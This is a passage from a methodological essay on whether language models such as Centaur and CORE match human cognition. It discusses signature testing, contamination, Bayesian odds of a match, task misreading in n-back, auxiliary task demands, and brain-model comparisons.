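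A yes-or-no score is too coarse. With only one task, E has to be either 0 or 1, and Centaur's overall score is about 0.30 or 0.42 depending on which is chosen. The method sets no threshold for how close a pattern has to be, so two researchers could look at the same pair of curves and give opposite scores. A yes-or-no score would also hide differences like the one in digit span, where models reminded of human limits and models working from notes both made unhuman errors, but in opposite ways. A distance between the human and simulated distributions would be easy to calculate and would show how close the match is. The coarse score doesn't undermine the paper's main argument, because Centaur already gets full marks for errors and a finer score could only lower them.

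### A comparison with the outcomes supplied

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to show that Centaur's fit is not unusual. They gave the two-step task to five general-purpose models and estimated how often each would make the choices a human had made, from 150 answers to each of 300 decisions. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.54, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 about 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.56 and DeepSeek-R1 0.58, where lower is better. None had been trained on Psych-101, but all came close to Centaur's 0.51 and beat the specialised model's 0.61. The difference between Maverick and Centaur was not significant (p = 0.095).

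The models could consult a file that listed, for every trial, where each spaceship would go and which aliens would give treasure, although the paper describes them as informed only about the structure of the task and its rewards. The human participants and Centaur had to guess this from experience. When the researchers removed the current trial's rewards from the file, Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the 0.693 of a coin toss. The models' good fit evidently depended on being told the outcomes.

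The estimates also can't be compared directly with Centaur's. The researchers could not read most of these models' probabilities, so they counted answers over repeated calls, with randomness in word choice switched off. The remaining variation came from small irregularities between calls and may not reflect the models' real probabilities.

A second experiment asked the models to predict activity in 14 brain regions. Gemini's predictions had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human scans, but the instructions included an example of typical values for those regions. Since some regions are always more active than others in this task, copying the example would give a high correlation. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that correlations of this kind are weak evidence of human-like processing. That conclusion is reasonable, but it has little bearing on Centaur's own brain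 results, which come from a different method. The case against the ascription fallacy also doesn't depend on these experiments.

### The case for Centaur as a predictor

Centaur could be useful even if it works nothing like a mind. Namazova and colleagues, who criticized its behaviour, point out that AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. If a model predicts people's behaviour well, researchers can use it to see how much of that behaviour a theory does not yet explain.

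Binz and colleagues gave the example of an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. Given the data, DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted better than the three in the original study, scoring 181.7 on a measure of misfit that penalizes extra parameters. Centaur scored 72.5, which suggested that the rule missed a predictable pattern in people's choices. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not, and saw that people sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. A weighted mixture of the two strategies scored 71.7, which made it as accurate as Centaur while still simple enough to understand.

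The strongest evidence so far comes from *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026). Its authors include Schulz and Younes Strittmatter, who had worked on the critical study of Centaur's simulated behaviour. They built a system in which AI agents propose theories, design experiments to tell them apart, and revise whichever theory does worse. Centaur replaced human participants in all 25 rounds. They then tested the two resulting theories on ten experiments with real people.

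The theories had mean squared errors of 0.021 and 0.034 on the human choices, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two theories the system started from. Theories found by running the same system on people scored 0.018, though they had the advantage of being developed on those same ten experiments. Jagadish and colleagues argue that, for this purpose, a stand-in for people only has to be right about the differences that separate one theory from another.

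This was a single run on a favourable task. The experiments resembled one in Centaur's training data, participants got no feedback, and the trials did not depend on each other, so the failures to adapt that Namazova and colleagues found could not arise. The starting theories were also easy to beat, since both ignored the size of the differences between the products. Still, the researchers checked the results against people, so if Centaur had misled the system, they would have wasted some computing time but found out when the theories failed that check.

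### More data and a much smaller model

Psych-201 contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Binz and colleagues used it to test Centaur and to compare ordinary language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training made models worse at predicting people in nearly every comparison. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning. The loss from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the untuned models kept improving. Researchers who want a stand-in for human participants would therefore do better to start from an untuned model, as Centaur's makers did. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference to its predictions of that person.

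In October 2026, Binz and Schulz published a rival to their own model in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. CORE has roughly 100,000 times fewer parameters than Centaur and no prior training on ordinary text. It reads the transcripts as sequences of speech sounds and stores what it reads in layers of memory. Each layer updates its memory, H, at every step:

H_t = H_{t−1} diag(α_t) + diag(β_t) v_t k_tᵀ

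The first term makes old memories fade at a rate set by α. The second adds a new memory, where k is the cue for finding it later and β is the learning rate. The stored value, v, is the difference between the input and what the memory predicted, so CORE stores mainly what it did not predict. Psychologists have long used each of these ideas separately.

CORE predicted new participants' choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. This comparison favours CORE, which was trained on all of these experiments, while Centaur was trained on only some of them. A fairer comparison is with a Transformer of similar design trained on the same data, which CORE outperformed in all 62 studies. CORE and Centaur have very little in common internally, yet both predict a wide range of human choices. This is stronger support for Da Pelo and colleagues' point about inferring mechanisms from behaviour than their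 own two-step experiment provides.

Binz and Schulz also let CORE make its own choices and checked for 67 effects reported in the original studies. It reproduced 50, including all 11 concerning exploration but only 7 of 12 in language and social judgement, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory. This test of simulated behaviour is much broader than the one Centaur's makers ran in 2025. But an effect counted as reproduced if it was significant and in the right direction, whatever its size. The effects also came from experiments that CORE had trained on, so the match is again partly a result of training.

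## What a match or a mismatch can show

A match between a model and people, such as CORE's or Centaur's, can have several causes. The model may process the task much as people do. The structure of the task may make the same items hard for any solver, as in Dujmović's comparison of walking and driving to the same towns. Or the model may have learned the pattern from text, which contains people's mistakes and psychologists' papers about those mistakes.

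### How much a match is worth

The value of a match depends on how likely the rival explanations were to produce it. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds after a match = odds before × P(signature | human-like process) / P(signature | rival)

Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to use a human-like process or to imitate human text. Suppose also that a human-like process would show the signature 90 per cent of the time, and imitation 70 per cent. A match makes the odds 9 to 7, which raises the probability of a human-like process from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent. If imitation would show the signature just 10 per cent of the time, the same match would raise the probability to 90 per cent.

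| Chance that imitation shows the signature | Probability of a human-like process after a match | Probability after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

A signature is therefore useful evidence of a human-like process when rival explanations do not predict it. Finding a signature that almost any system would show means little, but its absence can still count against a human-like process.

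These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for most signatures. Researchers can roughly estimate them by giving the same items to systems that no one believes work like people, such as a program that only counts word pairs. If that program also has trouble with the items people find hard, the signature is weak evidence that a more sophisticated system works like a person.

Philosophers of science make a similar point when they ask for severe tests, which a false claim would probably fail. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was "practically incapable of finding flaws" in the claim. In the example, imitation passes the 70 per cent test more than half the time, so the test is not severe.

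Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine the logic of the inference itself. They find a common argument in the research literature, which runs roughly as follows:

- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what people do.
- This model correlates with human behaviour.
- Therefore it does what people do.

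The conclusion follows from the premises, but nobody has good grounds for the first one. Researchers can defend only its converse, that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with them. Inferring from the correlation that the model does what people do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it rained because the street is wet. Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with a clockwork clock and a digital clock that have identical faces. You can read the time from either, but you can't learn how one works by opening the other.

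They also note that researchers rarely treat a mismatch as evidence against a human-like process. For example, image-recognition networks can mistake a panda for a gibbon after a change to the picture that people cannot see. Researchers tend to conclude that such a network needs more work, and seldom that it was the wrong kind of model. But a match can raise the probability of a human-like process only if a mismatch could have lowered it.

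The fallacy invalidates a proof, but a match can still be evidence. A wet street makes rain more likely, unless someone has just washed the street, and Guest and Martin themselves do not recommend deductive rules for this kind of problem. The remaining difficulty is that neural networks are so flexible. Guest and Martin quote a 1988 complaint by the psychologist Dominic Massaro, who found that a single network could simulate results implying mutually exclusive mental processes, so it would have matched people whichever process they used.

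### Patterns learned from text

Contamination, which usually means that a model's training data included the test items, can hide a human pattern of errors or create one. It tends to make the model too accurate, because a model trained on the bat and ball problem with its solution can answer 5 cents. But psychologists have also published the wrong answers and how often people give them, so a model trained on this literature could answer 10 cents without anything like a human intuition.

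Shah and Varma give contamination as a reason to distrust a match that rests on one kind of test. They recommend several experiments on each phenomenon. This helps if the experiments have different weaknesses, but ten classic tasks from the same textbook would all be vulnerable to contamination.

New items with different wording and numbers stop a model from reciting "5 cents", but it may still have learned the type of puzzle and the error that goes with it. Testing for an effect that no one had published when the model was trained is safer. A theory that predicts errors on new kinds of problem, like the one Richardson and colleagues used, can suggest effects to test.

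Ordinary text is harder to rule out as a source. People sometimes write agreement errors like "the keys on the table is rusty". A model trained on their sentences could learn to predict the same errors in the same places. It would then show the pattern that memory interference produces in people, even if no interference occurred in the model. Researchers could test this by training one model on the original text and another on a copy with those errors corrected. If the second model still showed the pattern, imitation of the errors could not fully explain it.

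McCoy and colleagues look instead for signatures of the model's training task. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely string of words, even on a task such as decoding a simple cipher, where the likelihood of the message should not matter. This gives the rival explanation definite predictions, which are needed to calculate the odds. Not every such effect is unhuman, though, because people also use their expectations to fill in a message they can only partly decode.

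### A memory limit that was partly a misunderstanding

A model can also appear to show a human pattern because it is doing the wrong task. Gong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the n-back task and found that its performance dropped sharply between 1-back and 3-back. They concluded that it had a working-memory capacity of about three items, similar to people's.

In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) repeated the task with eight models, including GPT-3.5. Each model received 24 letters one at a time and had to name the earlier letter before answering whether it matched the current one. This let the researchers see which letter the model was using for the comparison. The table shows how often four of the models named the right letter.

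| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen 1.5 14B received instructions and a full worked example for the harder task, but it named the preceding letter almost every time, which is the correct answer in 1-back. Hu and Lewis point out that anyone would say a person who did this had misunderstood the task. They then gave the model short practice sequences with immediate corrections, as an experimenter might do with a participant, and it still failed to get two answers in a row right.

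Gemma 2 27B started out doing the 2-back task, but about halfway through the sequences it began naming the previous letter (a 1-back answer) more often than the letter two back. To find out why, the researchers replaced its earlier answers with 1-back answers. The more of these they inserted, the more often the model went on to give 1-back answers.

Llama 3.1 70B still named the right letter 57 per cent of the time on 10-back, and 72 per cent after seeing worked examples of all the easier versions. Scoring only its judgements of "identical" or "different" would have shown much less. Those judgements were right 72 per cent of the time on 10-back without the extra examples, but a model that always said "different" would have been right 67 per cent of the time, because eight of the 24 letters were matches.

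A drop from 1-back to 3-back can come from misreading the task or gradually losing track of it, as well as from limited memory capacity. Hu and Lewis claim only that these problems account for part of the poor performance. People can lose track of a task too, so Gemma's drift may have a human counterpart, though not the one Gong and colleagues proposed. CogBattery set minimum-performance gates to catch confused models, but recording which letter a model retrieves is more informative because it shows which task the model is actually doing.

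Misreading the task can weaken the evidence from either a match or a mismatch. Suppose that both kinds of system misread the task half the time, and take the better signature from the earlier example, which a human-like process shows 90 per cent of the time and imitation 10 per cent. If a misreading never produces the signature, a mismatch lowers the probability of a human-like process to 37 per cent instead of 10. If a misreading always produces it, a match raises the probability to only 63 per cent instead of 90.

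### Side demands

A model can also understand a task but fail it for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Developmental psychologists call such obstacles task demands. For example, a young child may know the answer but be unable to hold back a more tempting response. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that task demands would reduce performance most in weaker models, as they do in younger children.

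One study tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a harder and an easier method for each task. For analogies and trick questions, the harder method was writing an answer and the easier one was choosing between given answers. For grammar, the harder method was asking the model which of two sentences was better, and the easier one was checking which sentence the model gave a higher probability. A similar pair of methods tested predicting the last word of a passage. The easier method generally gave better results, and the gap was larger for smaller models. This link between the gap and model size was statistically significant for every task except the trick questions. In one model followed through training, the easier method also revealed abilities earlier.

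A gap between choosing and writing does not by itself show hidden ability. A model that knows nothing will be right half the time when it chooses between two answers and almost never when it writes its own, so it will show a large gap, which will shrink as models improve. The grammar test is a fairer comparison because guessing gives 50 per cent under both methods, but the interaction there was only just significant (p = 0.046), and in two of the model families the gap hardly changed with size.

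The easier method, forced choice, can also remove the evidence that signature testing needs. Hu and Frank gave models the trick questions from Hagendorff and colleagues, with only the correct answer and the tempting wrong one as options. Small models slightly preferred the correct answer, but when they could write anything, they mostly gave answers that were neither. A researcher who saw only the forced-choice results would think these models had overcome the human error, when they were not yet capable enough to be prone to it.

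### Ability with and without human limits

The distinction between what a system knows and what it does comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky called the two competence and performance. English speakers know the grammar of nested clauses, but they run out of memory and get lost in sentences such as "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives this example and argues that researchers should make the same allowance for machines before they infer from a machine's failure that it differs deeply from humans.

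When infants and animals fail a task, psychologists already check whether something other than the ability being tested is the cause. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, so the problem may be poor control of their hands. Sometimes a difference from humans remains after researchers work around such a limit. A chimpanzee's vocal tract might be all that prevents it from speaking, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

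Firestone suggests three ways to make a comparison fairer, with examples from vision:

- Give the machine a human limit. When researchers made networks look at pictures through a model of the human retina, the alterations needed to turn a "cat" into a "dog" also made the cat look more like a dog to people.
- Give people a machine's limit. Networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns as a crossword puzzle or a bagel, but they have to pick from a fixed list. People who had to pick from such a list agreed with the networks more often than chance.
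- Choose different materials for each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Networks showed no such collapse on patches chosen for people, but they did on patches chosen for networks.

His example of a difference that survived is in judging whether two shapes are the same. People find this trivial, but nine networks trained on it stayed at or near chance, and the researchers who trained them attributed this to a basic limit of networks without feedback connections. Soon afterwards, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argued in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary for this kind of visual reasoning. The failure of nine networks is much weaker evidence about all networks without feedback than about those nine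 and their training.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the argument to language models. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which avoids attributing knowledge to a machine. They argue that researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence but rarely consider that it may fail despite having it. In one study, people beat language models at choosing verbs in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

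This kind of defence needs a limit, because almost any failure could be attributed to some side demand. Models that solve letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" do worse when the puzzle uses a shuffled alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy, and defenders replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which models do badly. Millière and Rathkopf propose that something counts as a side demand only if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role when the system succeeds. The rule is sensible, but researchers can seldom tell from behaviour alone whether it applies, so they will usually have to look inside the model.

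They also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it reaches the answer differently from people. A network with a general method for addition can add, whether or not people use that method, while a lookup table of memorised sums can't, because it fails on new ones. A pattern of performance unlike people's is therefore evidence that the model uses a different process, but how good that process is has to be judged separately.

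In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a related bias. He calls it anthropofabulation and defines it as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's mistakes as slips. Signature testing partly guards against this bias because it compares models with records of what people did, including their mistakes.

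However, signature testing measures those mistakes, while the search for competence tries to exclude them. For example, a linguist who studies knowledge of grammar tries to remove the effects of limited memory, but those effects are the data for someone testing whether a model remembers like a person. A model that repeats 20 digits perfectly has the ability to repeat digits but still fails to match people, and making the test fairer should not remove that mismatch.

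### Prediction and controlled experiments

Researchers disagree about what a match must show before a model is useful to psychology. Shah and Varma propose a modest standard, the sufficiency criterion. It allows researchers to use a model to predict human performance if the model's performance profile matches people's and the task adaptation, linking hypothesis and comparison are reasonable. Shah and Varma consider prediction more important than explanation here, and argue that success on *n* tasks builds confidence that the model will also match people on the next one.

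How much confidence a match justifies depends on how similar the next task is to those already tested. Centaur's success at predicting people's choices between two slot machines carried over to three, but its predictions of their answers to logic questions were probably no better than guessing. A match on many similar tasks supports predictions about more tasks of that kind, which is often all a researcher piloting an experiment needs.

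Deep networks owe much of their reputation as models of human vision to their accuracy on photographs and their success in predicting which objects people misidentify. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) say they would rather see experiments that change one factor at a time to test a specific hypothesis.

People call a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin a cat, but most of the networks Firestone described called it an elephant. In ordinary photographs, cats have both the shape and the fur of cats, so a network that relies on texture can agree with people most of the time. Only a picture in which shape and texture conflict will reveal the difference. Average fit to reading times can also hide a mismatch, and researchers needed garden-path sentences to show how badly surprisal underpredicts some human delays.

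*MindSet* (2024) provides a toolbox of psychological experiments for testing vision networks in this way. It also criticizes a strong bias towards finding similarities between networks and humans and playing down differences.

Defending the networks, Schrimpf and his co-authors object that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without offering an alternative, and that they avoid the public benchmarks on which anyone could compare one. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, add that later networks often overcome the limitations of current ones, and that a good model should both predict and explain. The texture bias supports their first point, because networks learned to use shape when they were trained on pictures in which texture did not help identify the object. The original mismatch therefore reflected the networks' training more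 than their design.

The objection that there is no alternative model is weaker. Testing a network requires only a rival explanation of its success, such as "it is using texture", even if that explanation is far from a complete theory of vision. A benchmark measures how well a model predicts human behavior across the situations it samples, while a controlled experiment can show why the predictions succeed and when they are likely to fail.

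### Whether behaviour is enough

According to an older argument, behaviour can never settle which procedure people use. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, the philosopher David Buller starts from the principle that data are relevant only if they favour one competing theory over another. A result that both theories predict equally well does not change the odds between them.

He then applies the principle to response times. Suppose one theory implies that problem A takes more mental steps than problem B, and another implies the opposite. Even if people take longer over A, the second theory could still be right, because A may involve fewer steps that run more slowly in the brain. Converting a number of steps into a time requires knowing which brain processes carry out the steps and how long those processes take.

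Buller accepts that a lucky difference in speed is an unlikely explanation if many people take longer over A every time, but he says this judgement already assumes a stable link between each type of mental step and a type of brain process. Many cognitive scientists had claimed that they could study mental procedures without assuming such a link. Buller concludes that they have to study the procedures and the brain together.

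His argument shows that using response times to compare the theories requires an extra assumption, but that assumption may be weaker than he thinks. The theories can be compared if steps take roughly similar times on average, even if the same type of step does not always use the same type of brain process. Research on reasoning tokens needs a similar assumption, since a hundred tokens may not correspond to the same amount of human thought in an arithmetic problem as in a puzzle with coloured grids.

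Buller also rejects errors as evidence. If two theories both reproduce everything people do, they reproduce the same mistakes, so researchers can't use the mistakes to choose between them. This is true of perfect simulations, but no language model comes close to being one. In practice, researchers can use errors to rule out many candidates long before they have to choose between programs with identical outputs.

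Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, would require a model to match brain activity as well as behaviour. They accept that no two brains are alike, so they ask whether the model differs from a brain by more than brains differ from one another. For a chosen measure of distance M, they compare two sets of numbers:

Δ_organism = {M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)} for every pair of individuals *i* and *j*

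Δ_model = {M(X_m, Xᵢ)} for the model *m* and every individual *i*

X stands for the recorded brain activity or the activity inside the model. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. By this standard, some models are already close to the limit for a part of the monkey brain that helps to recognise objects, reaching about 90 per cent of the similarity between animals. They fall far short for a region in the frontal cortex.

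If a model passes a test by not differing significantly from people, the test is easiest to pass with little data. With three people, there are three distances between people and three between the model and people. Even if all the model's distances were larger than those between people, a standard two-sided rank test would give p = 0.10, which would not count as significant. The test therefore needs a minimum number of people, or a stated margin within which the model has to fall.

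Matching brain data does not prove that a model works the way the brain does, either. Guest and Martin point out that a recording of brain activity is not itself a mechanism, so a model can correlate with it for the wrong reasons. Centaur may have done so when it predicted activity in the part of the brain that moves the right hand. Matching brain activity is still worth seeking because it rules out more rival models than matching behaviour alone, but some rival might match the activity too.

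### Which people the model should match

A model can match one group of people and not another. Firestone observes that a small child would almost certainly score low for human-like behaviour on a benchmark based on adults, despite having a human brain. Many participants in the experiments described so far were American adults, and some of the signatures depend on that. Someone who once learned the state capitals feels drawn to Chicago over Springfield as the capital of Illinois. A person from another country may never have heard that Springfield is a capital, so they would have no conflict to resolve.

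Shah and Varma acknowledge that models trained mainly on Western text may not generalise to other cultures, and that they discuss only people with typical development. They also note that because training text combines the writing of many people, a model may not reproduce the range of behaviour found among individuals. Researchers disagree about whether asking a model to adopt a persona restores that range.

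Averages can hide a mismatch between a model and individual people. Suppose half of a group uses a strategy that fails only on odd-numbered questions, and the other half uses one that fails only on even-numbered questions. On average, 50 per cent of people get each question right. A model that answered by tossing a coin would match these averages but behave like nobody in the group. Comparing the model with one person at a time, as error consistency does, would reveal the difference. Feather and colleagues add that if a model is supposed to explain why individuals differ, copies of it should differ in the same way.

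Differences between populations can help separate the rival explanations. If a model's errors come from imitating English text, they should resemble the errors of English speakers more than those of people who speak another language. If they come from a limit that all people share, such as a small working memory, they should resemble both groups' errors about equally. To test this, a researcher would need a task on which the two populations are known to differ and that means the same thing to both.

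### Designs that separate the explanations

Some changes to an experiment make a match harder to obtain by other means. The simplest is to use new items, which are most useful when the expected human pattern is also new. If researchers also record the model's predictions before testing human participants, they cannot adjust the linking hypothesis to fit the results.

Testing several signatures helps if they are independent. Nine independent matches, each with odds of 9 to 7, provide about as much evidence as one match with odds of 9 to 1. Nine measurements from the same n-back task would not be enough, because a model that had misread the instructions could get all of them wrong, or all of them right, for the same reason. Signatures from different tasks or of different kinds, such as the type of error and the order of difficulty, are less likely to share a cause. Shah and Varma suggest also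 comparing the order in which abilities appear during training with the order in which children develop them, but warn that the model's order could simply reflect the order of its training text.

Interventions test a proposed cause directly. Hu and Lewis changed the record of earlier answers and showed that mistakes in it led to more mistakes. Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal vectors, by removing whatever is supposed to produce the human-like error and checking that the error goes away while the rest of the model's performance stays the same. Finding the relevant information inside the network doesn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers may decode features that contribute little to what the network does, and then read human processes into them.

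Finally, researchers can give people the model's version of the task. In n-back, participants would see all the earlier letters on the screen and type the letter they were comparing, as the models did. If people then made hardly any mistakes, their usual errors would depend on the letters disappearing, and a model that failed with the letters in view would not be showing the same limit. If people still accepted lures more often than other letters, the difficulty would lie at least partly in the comparison itself, and a model could share that difficulty.
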